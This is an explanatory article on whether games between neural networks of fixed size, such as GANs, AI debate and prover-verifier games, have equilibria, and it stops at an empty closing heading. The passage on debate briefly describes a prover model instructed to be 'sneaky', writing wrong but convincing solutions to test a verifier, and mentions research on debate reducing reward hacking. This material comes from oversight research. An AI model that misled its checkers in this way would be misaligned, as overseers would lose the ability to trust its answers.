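# Do games between neural networks of fixed size have equilibria?

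## What does it mean for two neural networks to be in equilibrium?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to raise one score. In adversarial training, the score depends on two networks, and a change that helps one hurts the other. Researchers have used this method to generate realistic images and to build systems that play Go, poker and StarCraft II. More recently, AI safety researchers have applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots. One model proposes an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides which model did better.

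The obvious end point of training a single network is a set of weights that no adjustment improves. With two networks, improving one changes the other's task, so the end point has to be a pair. Researchers hope to reach an equilibrium, a pair in which neither network could do better by changing alone, but one isn't guaranteed to exist. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that some of the instability engineers often see in this kind of training could come simply from the lack of an equilibrium.

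### Games, strategies and equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number, the payoff F(u, v), gives the result for both. One player chooses u and tries to lower the payoff, and the other chooses v and tries to raise it. In rock-paper-scissors, u and v are moves, and the payoff is 1 when the v-player wins, −1 when the u-player wins and 0 for a draw. Later, u and v will be the weights of two networks.

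| v-player ↓ / u-player → | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy is one fixed choice, such as always playing rock or, for a network, one fixed setting of its weights. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (u\*, v\*) in which neither player gains by changing only its own strategy, so F(u\*, v) ≤ F(u\*, v\*) ≤ F(u, v\*) for every u and every v. No cell of the rock-paper-scissors table is an equilibrium, because the loser would gain by switching, and in a draw either player would.

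A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws one for each play, and the payoff is the average over these draws. In rock-paper-scissors, if the u-player picks each move a third of the time, every reply wins, loses and ties equally often, so the average payoff is 0 whatever the v-player does. When both players mix this way, neither can gain by changing strategy, and the value of the game is 0. This works only if the draw stays hidden, because an opponent who sees it can play the winning reply. Random choices that the opponent cannot see before it must act are called private randomness. For networks, a mixed strategy is a mixture of networks, meaning a distribution over weight settings from which one network is drawn for each play.

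Now suppose the players go back to pure strategies and the u-player must commit first. The v-player sees the move and always wins, so the payoff is 1. In the reverse order it is −1. The difference, 2, is the minimax gap, the amount a player gains by committing second instead of first:

min over u of (max over v of F(u, v)) − max over v of (min over u of F(u, v))

The gap is never negative, since seeing the opponent's choice cannot hurt a player. If the game has a Nash equilibrium, the gap is zero, because at equilibrium either player could announce its strategy in advance without giving the opponent a better reply than the one it is already playing. A positive gap between pure strategies therefore rules out a pure equilibrium.

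Exact equilibrium is a demanding condition for networks, so much of the theory concerns approximate equilibria. A pair (u\*, v\*) is an ε-equilibrium if, for some number V, F(u\*, v) ≤ V + ε for every v and F(u, v\*) ≥ V − ε for every u. V stands in for the value of the game, and neither player can move the payoff more than ε past V in its own favour. Arora and colleagues use this definition. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, instead measure how much a player gains by deviating from the current payoff, which changes ε by at most a factor of two. Subtracting the two inequalities shows that a pure ε-equilibrium needs a minimax gap of at most 2ε. In rock-paper-scissors, ε would have to be at least 1, and every pair of moves is then an ε-equilibrium.

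### The running example: generative adversarial networks

Most of the theory grew up around the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). Its two players are a generator and a discriminator. The generator takes in random noise (a list of random numbers, h) and puts out a sample, for instance an image. The discriminator takes in an image, which may be real or generated, and puts out a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. With G for the generator, D for the discriminator and x for a real image, the payoff in its simple form is

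F(u, v) = average of D_v(x) over real data − average of D_v(G_u(h)) over random noise

If the discriminator gives real images 0.8 on average and generated images 0.3, the payoff is 0.5. Training adjusts v to raise that number and u to lower it. The original GAN used logarithms of the scores. The Wasserstein GAN, a later variant, uses the plain difference, and its discriminator may give any score as long as scores don't change too steeply between similar images.

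In theory, the game is in equilibrium when the generator reproduces the distribution of real data exactly and the discriminator gives every image the same score. Either condition alone makes the two averages equal and the payoff 0, so neither network can improve its result by changing on its own. This equilibrium requires a generator that can match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, point out that the restrictions engineers place on generators to keep training stable usually prevent this. If the generator can't match the data, an equilibrium may or may not exist, and both they and Arora and colleagues constructed games that have none.

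### One game, two descriptions

A player in this game literally chooses its network's weights, but it can equally be described as choosing what those weights produce. Under the second description, a discriminator is a function from images to scores, and a generator is a probability distribution over images. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) built their analysis in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* on this distinction because the payoff behaves differently under the two descriptions.

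A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A payoff is concave in v if a weighted average of two choices of v gives at least the same weighted average of their payoffs, and convex in u if a weighted average of two choices of u gives at most that. So when v is chosen to maximize the payoff and u to minimize it, a player who averages two strategies does at least as well as the average of their results.

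Averaging two networks' weights does not generally average their payoffs. For example, the discriminator D(x) = a·max(0, cx) + b·max(0, dx) computes D(x) = x when a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, and also when a = c = −1 and b = d = 1. Halfway between these settings, all four weights are zero and the network outputs 0 for every input. If the real data average 1 higher than the generated data, the payoff is 1 at both settings and 0 halfway between them, so it is not concave in the discriminator's weights. If the real data average 1 lower, the payoff is −1 at both settings and 0 halfway between them, so it is not convex either.

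Averaging the behaviour of two discriminators, meaning their scores, gives exactly the average of their payoffs, because the formula only adds scores up. The behaviour of two generators can be averaged by tossing a coin for each image to decide which one produces it, and the payoff again averages exactly. This is not true in general if their images are averaged pixel by pixel. With the logarithms of the original GAN, the payoff is still concave in the discriminator's function and linear in the generator's distribution.

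A network of the same size may be unable to produce the blend. The set of behaviours that networks of a given size can produce is their strategy class. A network with a single max(0, ·) unit draws a line with one bend. The average of two such networks generally has two bends, which no network with one unit can draw. So at a fixed size, the payoff has the right shape over behaviours, but the set of behaviours is not convex. Working with weights instead can give a convex set, such as a box, but the payoff then has the wrong shape.

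### Why the classical theorems need convexity

The theorems that guarantee an equilibrium require both halves. Von Neumann's theorem of 1928 covers players who mix over finitely many options. The mixtures form a convex set, and the average payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) extends the theorem to any two convex, compact sets (roughly, closed and bounded ones). The minimax gap is then zero if the payoff is continuous, or nearly so, and satisfies a weakened form of the concave-convex condition.

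Sion's proof shows fairly clearly where convexity is needed. Suppose there were a gap, and let c be a number inside it. Then for any choice the v-player makes, the u-player has a reply that brings the payoff below c, and for any choice the u-player makes, the v-player has a reply that brings it above c. By compactness, finitely many replies on each side are enough, so take the smallest lists that suffice. Sion finds a blend of the v-player's listed replies against which all the u-player's listed replies bring the payoff below c, and because of the payoff's shape, so does any blend of them. The same argument with the players swapped gives a blend of the u-player's replies against which every blend of the v-player's brings the payoff above c. If these two blends are played against each other, the payoff must be both below and above c, which is impossible. The argument cannot start without blends.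 The three pure moves of rock-paper-scissors have no blends between them, and the gap of 2 remains.

This also explains why the first GAN theory seemed to settle whether an equilibrium exists. *Generative Adversarial Networks* treats players with infinite capacity, choosing among all probability densities, and any blend of two densities is itself a density. Goodfellow noted in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that results relying on convexity do not carry over to real networks, which are trained by changing their weights. Allowing mixtures of networks is one way to restore convexity.

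### When one player moves first

A Stackelberg equilibrium applies to games in which one player, the leader, moves first. The leader commits to a strategy, anticipating that the follower will play its best reply. In rock-paper-scissors with pure strategies, a leader playing rock and a follower playing paper form a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the leader would also lose with any other commitment. They do not form a Nash equilibrium, because the leader would switch to scissors if the follower kept playing paper.

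Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019), stress that the standard GAN formula is sequential, with the generator leading. They also stress that the leader's best commitment, which gives a Stackelberg equilibrium, always exists for a continuous payoff on a compact set, even when no Nash equilibrium does. Gidel and colleagues accept this reading for cases such as an attacker who studies a finished classifier. They doubt it for GANs, where both networks take small steps in turn and neither reaches a best reply to the other. Their view seems more useful for asking whether training can settle, because a leader that keeps training will leave a Stackelberg equilibrium as soon as the follower lags behind its best reply.

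### Debate and prover-verifier games

AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check directly. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents take turns making short statements, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. Both agents learn by playing this zero-sum game against copies of themselves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applies a current form of debate to mathematics problems. "Alice" writes a solution and "Bob" writes a critique, with the same weights used for both roles. A weaker language model with frozen weights then votes eight times on whether Alice is right. Alice's reward is the fraction r of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. The rewards sum to 1 instead of 0, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. Theoretical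 guarantees for debate vary in strength. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, has a Stackelberg guarantee, which means that for every dishonest strategy of Alice's, Bob has some winning reply, though the reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes honesty a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does.

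A prover-verifier game trains one network to check another's claims. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game that rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover whenever the verifier says "yes", correct or not. The game is not zero-sum, since both players gain from a correct "yes". The goal is a protocol that is complete (some prover can always convince the verifier of a true "yes") and sound (no prover can convince it of a false one). The equilibria depend on who commits first. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, the Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send uninformative messages. If they commit at the same time, complete and sound protocols are Nash equilibria, but so is the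 useless pair in which the verifier ignores the prover. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the game to language models. A larger prover writes solutions to school mathematics problems, with instructions to be either "helpful" (correct and convincing) or "sneaky" (wrong and convincing), and a small verifier scores them. The paper's theorem also has the verifier commit first, as does the one in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), where a separate translator rewrites a solver's answer for the verifier to read.

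### What "fixed size" fixes

A network's capacity is what it can represent given its architecture and number of weights. Arora and colleagues measure it by counting the weights. Gidel and colleagues distinguish capacity from bounded computation, an older topic in game theory in which the computing time a strategy uses reduces the player's payoff. They introduce the limited-capacity equilibrium, a pair of networks that no opponent from a stated smaller class can beat by more than ε.

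For the networks in a GAN, limiting the number of weights nearly amounts to limiting computation, because a standard generator or discriminator runs once and uses each weight a set number of times. A language model runs again for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so it can do a little computation or a great deal with the same weights. Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel debate experiment in which Wells and colleagues capped their model's reasoning at 768 tokens. The cap makes the model a weaker player without changing its number of weights. The strategy class for debaters and provers therefore depends on how long the model may reason as well as on how many weights it has.

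Oliehoek and colleagues add a limit on the search for better weights. Their resource-bounded equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies in which neither player can find a better reply with the computation it has. A better network may well exist that training has not found.

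## Why can two networks of fixed size have no equilibrium?

Training can fail to find an equilibrium because its search is limited, but it can also fail because no equilibrium exists. Arora and colleagues show this with a game in which each network has a single weight, so the best replies can be worked out by hand.

### Three points on a circle

The real data are points on a circle, at 0°, 120° or 240° with probability 1/3 each. The generator's one weight is an angle θ, and it always produces the point at θ. It can match any one of the real points but never all three. The discriminator's one weight is an angle φ, and it gives a point at angle x the score

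D_φ(x) = exp(−10 · d(x, φ)²)

where d(x, φ) is the angle between x and φ in radians, at most π. The score is 1 at φ itself, about one half at 15° from φ, and 0.00002 at 60°. In effect the discriminator is a narrow bump that can cover one real point at a time. The payoff is the average score of the real data minus the score of the generated point:

F(θ, φ) = ⅓ · [D_φ(0°) + D_φ(120°) + D_φ(240°)] − D_φ(θ)

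Suppose the generator commits first. Wherever it puts its point, some real point lies at least 120° away, and the discriminator moves its bump there. The real data then score 1/3 on average and the generated point scores almost 0, so the payoff is about 1/3. The payoff can't be much higher, because the bump can't cover two real points.

Now suppose the discriminator commits first. The generator can then put its point at the centre of the discriminator's bump, wherever that is, and score 1. The real data average at most about 1/3, so the discriminator can guarantee itself at most about 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. The minimax gap is therefore about 1, although the payoff only ranges from about −1 to 1/3.

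Both players can choose any angle, but the three real angles are enough to see the pattern:

| Discriminator ↓ / Generator → | 0° | 120° | 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 120° | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| 240° | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |

The generator does better when its angle matches the discriminator's, and the discriminator does better when the angles differ. From any pair of angles, including those not in the table, the discriminator could raise the payoff to about 1/3 or more by switching alone, and the generator could lower it to about −2/3 or less. These two payoffs are 1 apart, so at least one player could always gain about 1/2 or more by switching. No pure ε-equilibrium therefore exists with ε much below 1/2. The pair closest to equilibrium puts the bump on a real point and the generated point about 15° to the side. The payoff is then −1/6, and each player could still gain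 1/2.

If the players take turns making their best reply, the generator chases the discriminator forever. When the generator is at 0°, the discriminator moves to 120° or 240°, which are equally good. The generator follows it there, and the discriminator moves away again. Each move changes the payoff by about 1, so the weights never settle. Arora and colleagues prove that this happens from any starting point.

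Two networks of fixed size can have no equilibrium because a player's payoff can have separate peaks. In the circle game, when the generator is at 0°, the discriminator does equally well at 120° and 240° but earns almost nothing halfway between them, at 180°. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) proves that a pure equilibrium exists, for suitably bounded weights, if each player's payoff is quasi-concave in its own weights. This means that the weights that earn at least any given payoff form a convex set, so a player can't have two separate peaks with a valley between them. The circle game breaks this condition. A game that breaks it may still have an equilibrium, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

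A cycle of best replies doesn't prove that a game has no equilibrium. In the one-point game, the minimax gap proves it. In a second example, Arora and colleagues give the generator three points and the discriminator three bumps, whose scores it averages. This game has an equilibrium, with one point and one bump at each real angle. The generator then reproduces the data exactly, so the payoff is 0 whatever the discriminator does. The generator can't improve its score by moving its points, because each is already at the top of a bump. But if all three generated points start at 0°, best replies never reach this equilibrium. Each bump moves close to 120° or 240°, so one of these angles receives at least two bumps, and the generator moves all its points there. The three points are then together at a real angle again, and the cycle continues.

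### Generators that can copy the data

When the generator can reproduce the data, the equilibrium described earlier exists in the original GAN. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the same holds for a broad family of related GANs and for Wasserstein GANs. They consider this equilibrium of little interest for learning, because engineers train on a finite set of examples, and a generator that reproduces exactly that set has only memorised it.

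Zhang (2022) showed in *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* that a game whose payoff comes from finite samples can have no equilibrium even when the generator could produce the true distribution. The data are random signals whose statistics don't change over time. The generator filters random noise into signals of the same kind, and one setting of its filter reproduces the true distribution exactly. The discriminator picks a direction, projects each signal onto it and squares the result. The payoff is the squared difference between the average of these squares for the real samples and the average for the generated ones.

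Since the real samples and the noise samples are independent random draws, their statistics never match exactly, and the discriminator can always find a direction in which they differ. But once it chooses a direction, the generator has only one number to match, which it can do by rescaling its filter. The payoff then falls to 0, and the discriminator moves to another direction. Zhang proves that with probability 1 this game has no equilibrium. If the discriminators instead come from a family that respects the signals' symmetry in time, the game with the same generators has a unique equilibrium. So whether an equilibrium exists depends on what both networks can do, and making the generator just powerful enough to express the true distribution doesn't guarantee one.

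### A generator that cannot spread out

Farnia and Ozdaglar's main theorem concerns generators that can't match the data distribution. The data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ > 1 in every direction. The linear generator multiplies normally distributed noise by a matrix and adds a shift. The matrix is capped so that it can't stretch the noise, and this cap stands in for the restrictions that engineers place on real generators. The generated distribution is always narrower than the data distribution, and the game has no equilibrium. The theorem covers the original GAN and many of its variants, the Wasserstein GAN in one dimension, and W2GAN, a variant that measures squared distance.

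In the one-dimensional Wasserstein case, the data are σz and the generator produces sz + m, where z is standard normal noise, the spread s is between −1 and 1, and the mean m can be any number. The discriminator D can be any function whose slope stays between −1 and 1.

The generator that comes closest to the data has s = 1 and m = 0. Each value z it generates can be paired with the real value σz, which has the same rank in its own distribution. The two values are (σ − 1)|z| apart, and the slope limit means no discriminator can score them further apart than that. The discriminator D(x) = |x| reaches this limit for every pair, so it is a best reply to this generator. The payoff is σ − 1 times the average of |z|, which is about 0.80 when σ = 2.

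Now freeze |x| and let the generator reply. This discriminator gives higher scores to values further from zero. The generator can't get there by spreading out, since its spread is capped, but it can get there by shifting its mean. With σ = 2 and s = 1:

| Generator's mean m | Payoff against the frozen discriminator \|x\| |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −0.42 |
| 10 | −8.40 |

The generator can gain without limit this way. But if it moves to m = 2, the best discriminator becomes |x − 4|, the payoff rises to 2.02, and the generator now gains by moving left. The same pairing argument shows that the best discriminator is always a V, |x − c|, with c = σm/(σ − |s|). The generator can always gain by moving away from the V's point, so no pair is an equilibrium. There is still no equilibrium if the mean is capped as well, because the generator would move to one end of its range, the V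 would shift towards that end, and the generator would then move to the other.

The minimax gap is 0.80 for σ = 2, and it grows in proportion to σ − 1. If the generator commits first, it can hold the payoff to 0.80. If the discriminator commits first, the generator can set s = 0 and put all its output where the score is highest. The discriminator then can't guarantee more than 0, which it gets by scoring everything the same.

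The discriminator in this game can be any function within the slope limit, which no network of fixed size could match. For the original GAN, the theorem doesn't limit the discriminator at all. Both players in the circle game are crude, but here a weak generator is enough to rule out an equilibrium, even with a stronger discriminator. The generator has all the weights it needs, but one of them would have to be larger than 1, which the game doesn't allow.

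A game can have an equilibrium even when the generator cannot match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar reverse the example, making the data narrower than the noise (σ < 1) and requiring the generator to stretch the noise by a factor s of at least 1, so the generated distribution is always too wide. The best discriminator against s = 1 and m = 0 is −|x|, which gives higher scores to values nearer zero. The generator's best reply is to be as narrow and central as it can, which it already is, so the pair is an equilibrium. With σ = 1/2 the payoff there is 0.40, so the discriminator still tells real from generated data better than chance.

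The generator's payoff has a different shape in the two cases. A generator that is too narrow does worst in the middle and can improve by moving either left or right, much like the discriminator's choice between 120° and 240° on the circle. A generator that is too wide has a single best position.

These examples show that a game can lack an equilibrium, but they give little evidence of how often this happens between large networks. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) still lists the possible lack of an equilibrium among the open difficulties of games between deep networks. The paper also describes it as plausible that broad families of such games have equilibria that algorithms can find.

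### Testing trained networks against a frozen opponent

Nobody can compute exact best replies for networks with millions of weights, but an experimenter can partially test for an equilibrium by freezing the discriminator and continuing to train the generator. If the payoff falls, the pair was not an equilibrium.

Farnia and Ozdaglar ran this test on three standard kinds of GAN. Two were Wasserstein GANs, and the third was a version of the original GAN whose discriminator can't change its score too steeply. They trained each kind for 200,000 generator steps on handwritten digits (MNIST) and, separately, on photographs of faces (CelebA). Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six runs, the payoff dropped quickly from the start and the images lost their quality completely.

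The falling payoff shows that none of these six pairs was an equilibrium, or even a local one, since the generator improved by taking small steps from its existing weights. The games could still have equilibria at weights that training never reached. A pair that passes this test might also not be an equilibrium, because training the discriminator further, or using a better optimiser for the generator, might still find an improvement.

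Farnia and Ozdaglar count the ruined images as further evidence, arguing that at an equilibrium the images should at least have kept their quality. I give this little weight, for two reasons.

Barnett (2018) proved in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* that, against any fixed discriminator with continuous scores, the ideal generator produces only images that share the highest score, usually a single image. Some collapse is therefore the normal result of freezing a discriminator. At the equilibrium with a perfect generator, the discriminator gives every image the same score, so the generator could drift into producing noise without changing the payoff, which is the quantity used to test for an equilibrium.

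*On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan, 2021) confirmed the result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Again the generator lowered its payoff while its images got worse. The paper also gave more direct evidence by measuring how the payoff curves around the trained generator's weights. It curved upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so the generator was at a saddle, whereas a local equilibrium would require a minimum.

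Sidheekh and colleagues also discuss a two-sided version of the test, the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player in a pair could gain by changing while the other stays the same. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium, and in the circle game it is at least about 1 for every pair.

### How training can settle without an equilibrium

If these pairs weren't equilibria, it is odd that training stayed near them and produced good images. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) reports the same combination in two kinds of GAN, where training reached a stable point and the images were good, but the generator was at a saddle point of its loss. The paper attributes this to dynamic stability, which means that a position that is unstable against a fixed opponent can be stable against one that keeps responding. Similarly,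 a ball rolls off a stationary saddle but stays in the middle if the saddle rotates fast enough.

A small zero-sum game shows the effect:

F(u, v) = −½u² + 2uv − v²

For any fixed v, the u-player can push the payoff as low as it likes by moving far enough away, so the game has no equilibrium. Yet if both players repeatedly take small steps in their own favour, they spiral in to u = 0, v = 0 and stay there. This happens because when u moves away from 0, the v-player's best reply is v = u, which makes the payoff +½u², and the u-player then does better by moving back towards 0.

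Berard and colleagues conclude that reaching a local equilibrium may matter less than researchers had assumed. At the least, a missing equilibrium and unstable training are separate problems. Arora and colleagues suggest that the first causes the second, which may be right for some GANs. But networks can train smoothly in a game that has no equilibrium, and in Arora and colleagues' own three-point example, an equilibrium exists but the players never reach it by playing best replies.

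### Proximal equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a replacement for the Nash equilibrium that takes the discriminator's response into account. They no longer judge a change of generator against a frozen discriminator D\*. Instead, the discriminator may adjust, at a price that grows with the distance it moves:

adjusted payoff of G = max over D of [F(G, D) − (λ/2) · ‖D − D\*‖²]

A pair (G\*, D\*) is a λ-proximal equilibrium if D\* is a best reply to G\* and no other generator has an adjusted payoff below F(G\*, D\*). The parameter λ sets the penalty for moving the discriminator. In the limit of infinite λ, the discriminator can't move and the definition becomes the Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0 it moves freely, and the definition becomes the Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator as leader. Lowering λ can only add equilibria. In the small game above, the adjusted payoff at v = 0 is (2/(2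 + λ) − ½)u², so u = 0, v = 0 is a proximal equilibrium for every λ up to 2.

They then repeated their six frozen-discriminator runs with the adjusted payoff and λ = 0.1, which let the discriminator take 50 optimisation steps for each response. In five runs the payoff and the images changed little. In the sixth, a Wasserstein GAN trained on faces, the payoff still fell, but only a third as much as before. These pairs look close to local proximal equilibria, although a small penalty for moving also makes the test easier to pass. Training on the adjusted payoff from the start improved image quality on CIFAR-10. The Inception score, a standard measure of quality and variety, rose from 4.16 to 4.56 for one size of Wasserstein GAN and from 2.52 to 4.23 for another.

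The existence theorems cover Wasserstein GANs and rely on convexity assumptions. For W2GAN, the set containing each generator's best discriminator must be convex. The linear generators in the normal-distribution example meet this condition, so that game has a proximal equilibrium even though it has no Nash equilibrium. For neural generators of fixed size, the set need not be convex, because a blend of two best discriminators may not be the best discriminator against any generator the network can produce. Missing blends are also why the classical guarantees don't apply.

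The ordinary Wasserstein GAN needs a similar convexity condition and a second condition on distances. When the real data are matched to the generated data with the smallest average distance, every real point must lie at least some minimum distance from its partner, for every generator. The one-dimensional example breaks this condition, because the generator with s = 1 and m = 0 matches real values near zero to generated values near zero. The conclusion also fails in this example. With σ = 2, a small shift m lowers the payoff against |x| by about 0.4m², while a discriminator that is penalized for moving away from |x| can recover only an amount of order m³/λ. For any λ above 0, a small enough shift therefore benefits the generator, and only the Stackelberg equilibrium at λ = 0 remains. Sidheekh and colleagues write that a proximal equilibrium is guaranteed to exist, which is too strong for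 this game.

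## Why does a mixture of networks bring an equilibrium back?

The classical theorems require blends of strategies, and a network of fixed size usually can't reproduce a blend of two others. A player that mixes doesn't need a single network to reproduce the blend, because it keeps both networks and draws one at random for each play.

Suppose a generator uses the weights u₁ with probability p and u₂ with probability 1 − p. Against a fixed discriminator v, its average payoff is

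p · F(u₁, v) + (1 − p) · F(u₂, v)

This expression is linear in p, however F varies with the weights. The same holds for distributions over all weight settings. If P is the generator's distribution and Q the discriminator's, the payoff F(P, Q) is the average of F(u, v) over independent draws of u from P and v from Q. It is linear in each distribution when the other is fixed. Choosing at random between two mixtures gives another mixture, so the set of strategies is also convex. Both parts of the convexity requirement therefore hold for any architecture.

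Arora and colleagues point out that the payoff need not be linear in the discriminator, so picking one of two discriminators at random can give a different expected payoff from averaging their scores. This doesn't affect the theorems below, which average payoffs rather than scores.

### From finite games to continuous weights

If each player has finitely many pure strategies, von Neumann's theorem guarantees mixtures P\* and Q\* and a value V such that F(P\*, v) ≤ V for every v and F(u, Q\*) ≥ V for every u. Neither player can gain by switching to a pure strategy, or to another mixture, because a mixture's payoff is an average of pure payoffs. Sion's argument, which requires blending replies, now works because any mixture of replies is an allowed strategy.

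Weights normally range over a continuum, which gives each player infinitely many pure strategies. Glicksberg's theorem of 1952 covers this case if each player's set of weight settings is compact and the payoff is continuous in the weights. Glicksberg used a fixed-point theorem, but zero-sum games allow a more elementary proof:

1. Lay a finite grid over each player's weight settings, fine enough that moving any setting to the nearest grid point changes the payoff by at most ε, whatever the opponent plays. Compactness and continuity together guarantee that such a grid exists.
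2. Restrict both players to their grids. The game is now finite, so von Neumann's theorem gives it a mixed equilibrium with some value V.
3. Let the players leave their grids again. Any weights a player picks do at most ε better than the nearest grid point, and no grid point beats V. The pair is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the full game.
4. Repeat with finer and finer grids. Because the weight sets are compact, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a pair of distributions. Because the payoff is continuous, neither player can move it past the limiting value, so the pair is an exact equilibrium.

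The number of grid points needed grows exponentially with the number of weights, but much smaller mixtures are enough. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (Holzman, 2023) also solves finite parts of an infinite game that ends in a win or a loss, and then takes a limit.

Arora and colleagues state the existence result for neural networks and credit it to von Neumann, although continuous weights require Glicksberg's version of the theorem. They assume that the weights lie within a ball of radius 1 and that the networks' outputs change at a limited rate as the weights change. The original GAN payoff doesn't quite fit, because the logarithm of a score falls without limit as the score approaches 0. Engineers often replace log x with log(δ + (1 − δ)x), which never falls below log δ.

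### Stored networks make the game finite

The proof is simpler for networks that run on actual computers. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a network with n weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bn) settings. Oliehoek and colleagues use this fact to define a finite version of the GAN game. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that this game has a mixed equilibrium, without any assumption about continuity or the size of the weights. The finite game includes every network the computer could store, so nothing is lost in practice.

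Even if the networks have only 1,000 32-bit weights, each player has about 10⁹⁶³³ strategies, so the payoff table is too large for anyone to solve the game directly.

In finite games with mixtures, every local equilibrium is also a global one. If a better pure reply exists, a player gains by giving it a little probability, however different its weights are. Ordinary training can't do this, because it changes the weights of one network in small steps and may have to pass through worse settings to reach the better reply.

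Oliehoek and colleagues therefore train a growing pool of networks. In each round, their method trains a new network for each player against the opponent's current mixture and adds both to a small table of payoffs. It then solves that table exactly to get new mixtures. It stops when neither new network improves on the current mixtures, so the result is a resource-bounded equilibrium.

### The circle game, solved

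In the circle game, the real data are equally likely to be at 0°, 120° or 240°. The game has no equilibrium when each player uses a single network, and the generator loses about 1/3 if it commits first. Every row and column of the payoff table for the three real angles sums to 0, which suggests that both players should choose each angle a third of the time.

If the generator does this, its output has the same distribution as the real data, so the payoff is 0 against every discriminator.

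If the discriminator puts its bump on each real angle a third of the time, the real data score 1/3 on average. A generated point scores a third of the combined height of the three bumps at its angle. That score is at most 1/3, so the payoff is never below 0. Only points at the real angles score 1/3, so the generator would do worse anywhere else, and at 60° the payoff would be almost 1/3. The two uniform mixtures are therefore an exact equilibrium with value 0.

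The discriminator has to mix here even though it ends up unable to tell real from generated data. If its class included a discriminator that scores every point the same, it could use that one without mixing. But every discriminator in this game has a bump, and the generator would move to the top of any fixed bump.

A smaller mixture doesn't help the generator at all. Each generated point is less than 60° from at most one real angle, so with two generated points, some real angle is always at least 60° from both. The discriminator puts its bump there, whatever probabilities the generator gives the two points.

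| Generator's strategy | Payoff when the discriminator replies |
|---|---|
| Any single angle | about 1/3 or more |
| Any mixture of two angles | about 1/3 or more |
| The real angles with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 | about 0.03 |
| The real angles with probability 1/3 each | 0 |

Adding a second network to the mixture doesn't reduce the generator's loss, but adding a third removes it entirely. Small errors in the probabilities raise the loss only slightly, because the discriminator can win only the shortfall at the angle that the generator covers least. The pool-growing method of Oliehoek and colleagues also works in this game. It starts with one network on each side, adds the real angles one after another, and stops at the uniform mixtures, up to tiny shifts.

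### Where even mixtures fail

Without Glicksberg's conditions, a game may have no equilibrium even in mixtures. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, give the example of "guess the larger number", in which each player picks a natural number and the larger number wins. For any distribution one player announces, some number is so large that the distribution reaches it less than 1% of the time, and an opponent who picks that number wins more than 99% of plays. The same argument works for any percentage below 100%. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the minimax gap between mixtures is therefore 1, so there is no ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/2.

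Unbounded weights can cause the same failure even when the payoff is smooth. An example is F(u, v) = tanh(v − u), where u and v can be any real numbers. The payoff rises from −1 to 1 as v overtakes u, so whichever player commits first, even to a mixture, the other can pick a weight large enough to win almost everything. If u can be at most A and v at most B, there is an equilibrium in which each player picks its largest allowed weight. The payoff is then tanh(B − A), so the player with the larger limit wins.

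Finite precision has a similar effect. If the players of the larger-number game can only store numbers up to N, both pick N, and the winner depends on the rule for ties. In the infinite game, the rule for ties makes no difference. The finite-precision argument proves that an equilibrium exists, but that equilibrium can depend more on the storage format than on the game.

Bounded weights don't guarantee an equilibrium, even in mixtures, if the payoff jumps. Suppose each player picks a number from 0 to 1 and the larger number wins, except that 1 loses to every other number. Against any mixture, the opponent can pick a number just below 1 that beats almost all of it, so this game has the same gap as before. The payoff in a debate between language models could jump if the debaters always wrote the most likely next word, because a tiny change in the weights can change the whole text. If they sample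 their words, a small change in the weights changes the probability of each transcript only slightly, so the average verdict is continuous in the debaters' weights even if the judge's verdict changes abruptly from one text to another.

The failure also occurs in games that weren't designed to show it. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026), a paper on learning from counterexamples, reports that one of its arguments breaks down because an infinite game has no minimax equilibrium.

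### Littlestone dimension

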